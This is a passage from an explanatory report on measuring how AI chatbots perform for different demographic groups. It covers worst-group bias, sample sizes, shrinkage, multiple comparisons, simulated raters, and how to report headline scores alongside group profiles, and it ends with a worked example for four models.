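Adding groups therefore makes every model look worse, and worst-group scores from studies with different numbers of groups aren't comparable. The bias also differs between models, and is largest when a model's true group scores are close together, since any group can then come out lowest by chance. In the four-model example, Model C has the highest true minimum, at 0.75 against 0.74 for Model B. With 50 judgments per group, however, the expected observed minimum is about 0.70 for Model C and 0.71 for Model B, so the order reverses.

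Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of inequality between groups are similarly biased, exaggerating the differences. With ten groups that all truly score 0.75 and 50 judgments each, the expected gap between the best and worst is about 0.19. The variance between groups is easier to correct, because the observed variance is on average the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors, which the evaluator can estimate and subtract.

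Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't remove the bias. Resampling adds more chance variation to what is already in the data, which further inflates the measured differences between groups. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both sources of variation. On an income dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

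### How many judgments a comparison needs

Before collecting data, an evaluator can calculate how many judgments a comparison needs. To detect a difference between true scores p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of independent judgments per model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For Models B and C in Group 3, with true scores of 0.74 and 0.75, this is 7.84 × 0.3799 / 0.0001, or about 30,000 judgments per model from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Having the same people judge both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because an easy prompt or a harsh rater then affects both scores. If the paired judgments correlate at 0.5, about 15,000 pairs are enough.

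Detecting large differences takes far less data. An evaluator needs about 40 judgments per model to distinguish Model A from Model D in Group 3, where they score 0.30 and 0.60 respectively. Small studies can therefore detect severe harm to a minority, but they can't determine which of two similar models has the higher worst-group score.

### Oversampling and resampling by rater

The simplest remedy is to collect extra judgments from small groups, as Petrova and colleagues did. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,500 judgments of Model A. Under proportional sampling, only 150 come from Group 3, and that group's standard error is 0.037. Collecting 500 from each group instead lowers it to 0.020. If the evaluator then weights the groups by population, the standard error of the overall mean rises only from 0.009 to 0.010.

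To build a test set of chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen sampled 35 positive cases for each of 11 labels from each of the five largest racial groups, or all the cases where there were fewer than 35. The model's average performance was 0.79 on this set, compared with 0.84 on the validation data. They had expected the drop because the test set was more diverse and difficult. Averages from such a test set also need to be reweighted by population.

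Extra ratings from the same people add less information than the same number of independent ratings, because a strict rater is likely to be strict about many prompts. Li and colleagues collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people, or 150 per person. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, this inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + 149 × 0.1 = 15.9. The 15,000 ratings are then equivalent to about 940 independent ones, and the 1,500 ratings from a subgroup of ten people to about 94.

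A bootstrap clustered by rater takes this into account:

1. From the raters in a group, draw the same number of raters at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all the judgments of each rater drawn, repeating them if the rater appears more than once.
3. Recalculate the group's score.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

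Resampling individual judgments rather than raters would make the confidence interval too narrow. To draw conclusions about prompts that weren't in the test, the evaluator needs to resample prompts too. With only five or ten raters in a group, even an interval computed by resampling raters is unreliable, and the evaluator has to recruit more people.

### Shrinkage and its danger

When more data isn't available, a statistical model can borrow information from other groups. The method called empirical Bayes, one of several that Herlihy and colleagues compare, pulls each group's observed score toward the overall mean:

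estimate = mean + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed score − mean)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true scores and σ is the standard error of this group's score. A small group has a large σ, so its estimate moves further toward the mean.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.75 and τ is 0.05. A group with 50 judgments has a σ² of 0.00375, so its own result gets a weight of 0.0025 / 0.00625 = 0.4. An observed score of 0.66 becomes about 0.71, which is sensible if the low score is mostly due to sampling error. But the formula also raises the score of a group that is truly harmed. If a group's true and observed scores are both 0.63, its estimate is 0.702, enough to pass a floor of 0.70.

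Shrinkage is riskiest for the smallest groups. If two of a group's six judgments are favorable, its own result has a weight of only 0.07, and its estimate is 0.72. An extreme result in a large group raises the estimate of τ, which weakens the shrinkage for every group. But the version Herlihy and colleagues use weights groups by size when it estimates τ, so six judgments among thousands hardly affect the estimate.

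Shrinkage still reduces error on average. In tests on hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found that empirical Bayes and two other shrinkage methods were much more accurate than separate group scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. One of these, their own structured regression, estimates effects for each attribute and each combination of attributes, and reduces effects that the data don't clearly support. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

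In the age and gender example, a regression with only one effect for age and one for gender would estimate 0.63 for women aged 60 and over, when their true score is 0.40. Structured regression adds effects for combinations of traits and can recover the 0.40, but only with enough data from older women to outweigh the penalty on those added effects. An evaluator who uses shrinkage should therefore show the raw score and its interval beside the estimate, and shouldn't conclude from the estimate alone that a small group's score is acceptable.

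### Many comparisons and a second sample

An evaluator who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm if the groups don't differ and the tests are independent. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen use, lowers this to at most 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

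The correction protects the model's developer from false accusations, but it makes harm to small groups harder to establish. If a group with 50 judgments scores 0.60 against a benchmark of 0.75, the p-value is about 0.014. That would be significant if it were the only test, but with 20 tests the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.0025.

Fewer tests mean a milder correction. Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests, so Sutariya and Petersen compare each group only with people who differ from it on every attribute. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. But this method would find nothing wrong in the example from Kearns and colleagues, because it would compare Black men only with white women and Black women only with white men, and the classifier treats the two groups in each pair identically. Comparing each group with everyone outside it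 would reveal the problem, and also takes only one test per group.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate bounds on group disparities, and these bounds hold for all groups at once. An evaluator can then flag groups for which the model clearly underperforms and certify groups for which it clearly performs well enough. A small group may fall into neither category, and reporting this is more informative than reporting that its difference wasn't significant.

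Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results. Splitting the raters at random into two halves solves this problem and also removes the bias from selecting the worst group. The evaluator finds the lowest-scoring group in one half and estimates that group's score from the other. With ten groups that all truly score 0.75 and 50 judgments per group in each half, the lowest score in the first half will be about 0.66, but the same group's expected score in the second half is 0.75. The evaluator has to split the raters rather than their individual judgments, because otherwise the same strict raters could lower the group's score in both halves.

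The method uses only half the data for each step, and the first half may pick the wrong group. The second half gives an unbiased estimate of that group's score, but the group's true score may be higher than the lowest true score among all groups.

### When simulated raters can stand in for people

Recruiting enough people from small groups is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to rate responses or prompts as a member of a group would. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave three models safety-related prompts and a demographic description, such as a college-educated Asian woman aged 18 to 25 living in a city. GPT-4o had the highest reliability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 out of 1, and the lowest sensitivity to demographics. Naseem and colleagues conclude that this kind of evaluation can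 be scalable and "demographically robust".

Neither result shows that the ratings match those of real people. A model can be perfectly reliable by applying the same stereotype every time. Low sensitivity to demographics is desirable only if real groups would agree about the prompts. Otherwise, the simulation hides the disagreement the evaluator wants to measure.

Williams and colleagues compared simulated and real respondents from ten demographic groups on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They simulated each group by describing it in the prompt and, separately, by fine-tuning a model on text written by its members. Fine-tuning came closer to the groups' answers on individual questions, while prompting was slightly better at reproducing how answers go together. Neither method matched the human pattern. The prompted model was Phi-3, which is small and old by current standards. Newer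 models may do better, but evaluators would need to check that for each group.

Williams and colleagues sampled each model 500 times per question. Repeated sampling gives a precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, but it doesn't add any human respondents. A standard error based on 500 simulated answers leaves out the most important uncertainty, which is how far the model's answers are from the group's. Earlier studies that Williams and colleagues cite also found that prompted models miss much of the variety within groups, so simulated raters are a poor way to find a minority within a minority.

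Simulated raters are most useful before the real evaluation, for testing the questions or searching a large table for cells that people should then rate. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* offers some support for the second use. Its synthetic test data identified the same underperforming subgroups as the reference results, although the task was to predict a known answer rather than to make a judgment about values.

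Simulated raters can also supplement human ratings if enough members of the group have rated a random sample of the same material. Suppose simulated raters accept 80% of 2,000 responses. On a random 200 of these, they accept 79% and real members of the group accept 70%. Subtracting the 9-point difference from 80% gives a corrected score of 71%, but its precision depends mainly on the 200 human judgments. This correction is impossible for a group with no human ratings, so its simulated score shouldn't appear in the profile as a measurement.

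## When to publish a single number, and what to publish with it

An evaluator with a reliable profile still has to decide whether to publish a single overall score above it. Statisticians face the same decision with composite indicators, which combine many statistics into one score for ranking countries on, say, competitiveness or innovation. *Composite indicators of country performance*, a critical assessment from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes them as useful because they condense a lot of information into an easily understood form, but warns that they can mislead and are easy to manipulate.

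### The case for one number

A school that can afford only one chatbot can choose more easily from a ranking than from a table in which three models each lead a column. If the profile by group is published too, the school can replace the publisher's weights with its own, which it can't do from the aggregate score alone. Suppose 60% of its pupils belong to Group 3 and 20% to each of the other groups. If pupils judge responses as their groups do, Model A scores 0.50 at this school and Model B scores 0.752, even though Model A has the highest population-weighted mean.

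In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes that a system learn each user's preferences, within safety limits that apply to all users, instead of one model serving everyone. Gârbacea calls this a Pareto improvement, because people with minority preferences would gain without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a personalization benchmark. The school would still have to choose between rival personalized systems, and a mean over users could hide the pupils whose preferences a system learns badly. The safety limits would also still be a single choice for everyone.

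Readers compare numbers more easily than tables. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (2022) repeats a 2005 list of pros and cons, in which one advantage is that a single index is easier to interpret than a trend across many separate indicators. The profile from Petrova and colleagues has 110 cells for each of its 28 models, and few people will read all of them. This is a good reason to put a number at the top of a report, but not to leave out the table below it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out ten steps for building an index. The seventh is a test of robustness, and the eighth, "Back to the details", breaks the index back into its components.

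A developer can also pick flattering rows from a large profile. If 28 models were equally good and their scores in 110 cells were independent, any given model would have a 98% chance (1 − (27/28)¹¹⁰) of coming first in at least one cell. Its developer could then advertise that result and ignore the rest. A single number prevents this only if someone other than the developer chooses the aggregation rule. In the four-model example, the sellers of Models A, B and C can each quote a standard rule under which their model wins. To prevent both problems, the evaluator should fix the headline rule before seeing any results and publish every row.

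A clear target does drive improvement, which is the last argument for a single number, but developers improve whatever the target measures. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found that about 30% of the prompts in a large LMArena dataset concern programming, so a developer who tunes a model to climb that leaderboard is working in large part for programmers. In 81 contests about political or historical disputes, one answer took a side and the other presented several viewpoints. The one-sided answer won 54% of them, which is too close to half to show a preference either way, so these votes give developers no clear reason to make answers more pluralistic. A better target can be about as clear as "raise the mean", for example "raise the mean without letting any group fall below 0.70".

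### The case for the profile

Readers can calculate a mean from a profile using whatever weights they like, but they can't recover the group scores from a mean. Scores by group and by dimension can also change which model suits a particular reader. In the data from Petrova and colleagues, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication style.

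A profile can also reveal a weak measurement. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner, so the ranking on that dimension rests on a minority of the votes. But more detail doesn't always affect the decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five dimensions, so someone who only wanted the overall favorite didn't need the results by dimension.

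Publishing a profile leaves readers to decide whose satisfaction counts most, and they may not notice that they are deciding. A reader who counts the rows in which one model beats another gives every group equal weight. The 22 groups in the same study consist of six age groups, eight ethnic groups and eight political groups. Five of the political groups are British and three are American, so this reader gives British politics more weight than American politics only because the table includes more British parties.

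Gârbacea argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values, and this is equally true when a reader combines them by eye. A headline score with a stated rule has the advantage of making clear that someone made a judgment, but readers who disagree with that judgment also need the profile to act on their disagreement.

### Whether the ranking survives other rules

A headline score is easier to defend when other reasonable scoring rules would have produced the same ranking. *FinTrace* (2026) tests how 13 models use software tools in long financial tasks and averages nine metrics into one score. It also removes each metric in turn and compares the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The lowest value was 0.974, which means that one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. Using the median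 of the metrics instead of the mean also swapped one pair, in the middle of the table.

*ATLAS* (2026), which tests 26 models on long texts, takes the harmonic mean of three category scores so that a serious weakness counts for more. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper gives 50.6, apparently by mistake). Using the arithmetic or geometric mean instead moved no model by more than three places. Using the minimum changed the ranking more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.945 in one of the two settings (1 means identical rankings).

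A high correlation between two rankings can mislead a reader who mainly wants to know which model is best. *What Comes Next?* (2026) ranks 32 combinations of models that continue stories in text, images and speech, and tests 18 other ways of combining the scores. Each alternative produced a ranking that correlated with the original at 0.905 or higher, but some changed the winner. Swapping the top two of 32 entries leaves the Spearman correlation at 0.9996. An evaluator should therefore report how often the winner changes, as well as the correlation.

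These benchmarks also combine measures of competence, which are more likely to agree with each other than scores from groups with conflicting values. In the four-model example, the rankings by population-weighted mean and by equal-weight mean have a Spearman correlation of −0.2.

### Adding a second figure or a condition

Publishing the worst-group score beside the mean takes little space and would reveal Model A's low score for one group, because "0.80, lowest group 0.30" looks quite different from "0.772, lowest group 0.74". These two numbers can still hide a large loss for another group. If Model A's score for Group 2 fell from 0.70 to 0.30 while its score for Group 1 rose to 1.00, the worst-group score would stay at 0.30 and the mean would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79.

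The restricted-utility rule ranks only the models that meet a minimum score for every group, so it would catch this loss if the minimum were above 0.30. It also gives a buyer a single winner. Because the winner can depend on the minimum, the headline should state it, as in "highest mean among models that score at least 0.70 for every group".

### Leaderboards with user-set weights

Another approach is to let readers choose the weights. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) offers a simple version. Its leaderboard averages scores over all languages by default, and users can switch to the ranking for one language. Many readers will never change the setting, so the publisher still has to justify the default.

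Jung and colleagues built a more flexible leaderboard from 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. With help from language models, they sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics, grouped these into 53 categories, and compared the ranking in each category with the overall ranking. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 in some categories, such as home maintenance, but only 0.60 in data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 of its 168 decisive contests.

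In the interface's left panel, users select categories, remove subcategories they don't need and adjust the weights. The right panel updates the ranking as they do so, with colored cells showing each model's win rate in each chosen category. Users can click a cell to read the prompts behind it.

Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. They thought aloud while picking the best of ten models for a particular use, such as a tutoring chatbot. One participant had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories that mattered to them. Another dismissed a 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. Two participants used the option to double a category's weight. A third, who was choosing a model for mathematics teaching, mentally discounted a poor result on comparing decimals instead of using the interface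 to adjust the weight, so providing an explicit control doesn't guarantee a record of users' real weights.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the participants chose better models than they would have from an ordinary leaderboard. Jung and colleagues warn that users' weights may reflect narrow objectives, limited understanding or the biases of their organization. Users could also adjust the weights until their preferred model wins. In the four-model example, they could do this for Model A, B or C, but not for Model D.

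The categories are also topics rather than groups of people. A user who gives more weight to health questions learns which models win on health questions, but not whether older women dislike the answers. Extending the design to groups would require recording who cast each vote. It would also create a new risk that a buyer who never thinks about Group 3 could set its weight to zero. A minimum score that users can't switch off would guard against that.

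### What researchers report now

Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects. Only 29 specified both a real population whose judgments defined success and one of the three pluralistic targets. Some of the 29 used more than one combination of target and population, for a total of 38.

| Target | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
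| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 |

The 14 subgroup entries come from 11 papers, 38% of the eligible works. The survey counts a paper among these 11 only if it evaluates results for subgroups; having demographic data isn't enough. These figures describe one collection of papers, not the whole field, and no second coder checked the classification.

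Practice varies among the best-known benchmarks. OpinionQA compares models with 60 American demographic groups, and WorldValuesBench covers groups defined by several attributes at once. VITAL, a healthcare benchmark, tests steering toward demographic groups. OvertonBench and PLURALEVAL both measure coverage against the whole population. Wu and Bodhwani therefore found no coverage benchmark that shows whether a model represents the range of views within a particular group. The leaderboard from Petrova and colleagues comes closest to combining a single score with a profile, because it reports both a census-weighted ranking with 95% intervals and the differences between groups. LMArena also publishes intervals, and Haghtalab and colleagues note that it shows models as tied when their intervals overlap.

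Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting. Every result should state:

- the pluralistic target that the model is supposed to meet
- the people whose judgments define success, and how the researchers sampled them
- how the researchers collected the judgments and the candidate responses
- how they obtained the model's responses or probabilities
- which metric tests the claim.

Any conclusion about a subgroup should be reported with cell sizes and uncertainty, alongside the aggregate score. The survey's standard doesn't include the weights, but its advice elsewhere is to choose the average based on the claim and, where feasible, to check conclusions under other plausible weights. A headline score should at minimum come with its weights and, where feasible, the results of that check.

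### A model report for the four models

Suppose a city wants one chatbot for all its residents and commissions a test of the four models. The first part of the report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Acceptability, the share of responses that residents find acceptable. The test doesn't measure coverage, steering or the match with opinion shares. |
| Population | Adult residents of the city |
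| Groups | Three groups by religious affiliation, with census shares of 70%, 20% and 10% |
| Prompts and responses | A random sample of residents' questions, with one response per model at its default settings |
| Judgments | 500 from each group for each model, all from different people |
| Headline rule | Highest population-weighted mean among models that score at least 0.70 for every group |
| Reason for the weights | The city wants to know how a randomly chosen resident would judge a response. |
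| Reason for the minimum | The city will offer no alternative chatbot, so it won't accept one that any group rejects more than three times in ten. |

The evaluators set the rule and the minimum before testing. The second part is the profile, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Population-weighted mean | Meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.800 (0.78–0.82) | No |
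| B | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.772 (0.75–0.80) | Yes |
| C | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) | 0.750 (0.72–0.78) | Yes |
| D | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.60 (0.56–0.64) | 0.720 (0.69–0.75) | No |

The headline is then "Model B, 0.772, with a lowest score of 0.74 from Group 3".

The third part is the sensitivity check, which begins with the weights. Suppose Group 3 has weight w and Group 2 has weight 2w. Model A's mean is then 0.90 − w and Model B's is 0.78 − 0.08w, so Model A leads only while w is below 0.12/0.92, or about 13%. The census puts Group 3 at 10%, but if its members make up 15% of the chatbot's users, Model B leads by 0.768 to 0.750. The evaluators can also use random weights, as *What Comes Next?* does, and multiply each group's share by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Model A then has the highest mean in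 about 77% of draws and Model B in the rest.

Model A's lead of 0.028 over Model B has a 95% range of −0.006 to 0.062, so the test doesn't establish that residents as a whole prefer Model A. Its deficit of 0.44 in Group 3 has a range of 0.38 to 0.50. Without the minimum, the city would be choosing Model A for an advantage that might not exist, despite a severe loss to Group 3 that sampling error can't explain.

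Model B wins under any minimum above 0.30 and up to 0.74. At 0.75, only Model C passes. Of the two models that meet the city's minimum, Model B has the higher mean for every value of w, but its lead of 0.022 is also within sampling error. The city could reasonably pick either, or collect more judgments of both before it decides.
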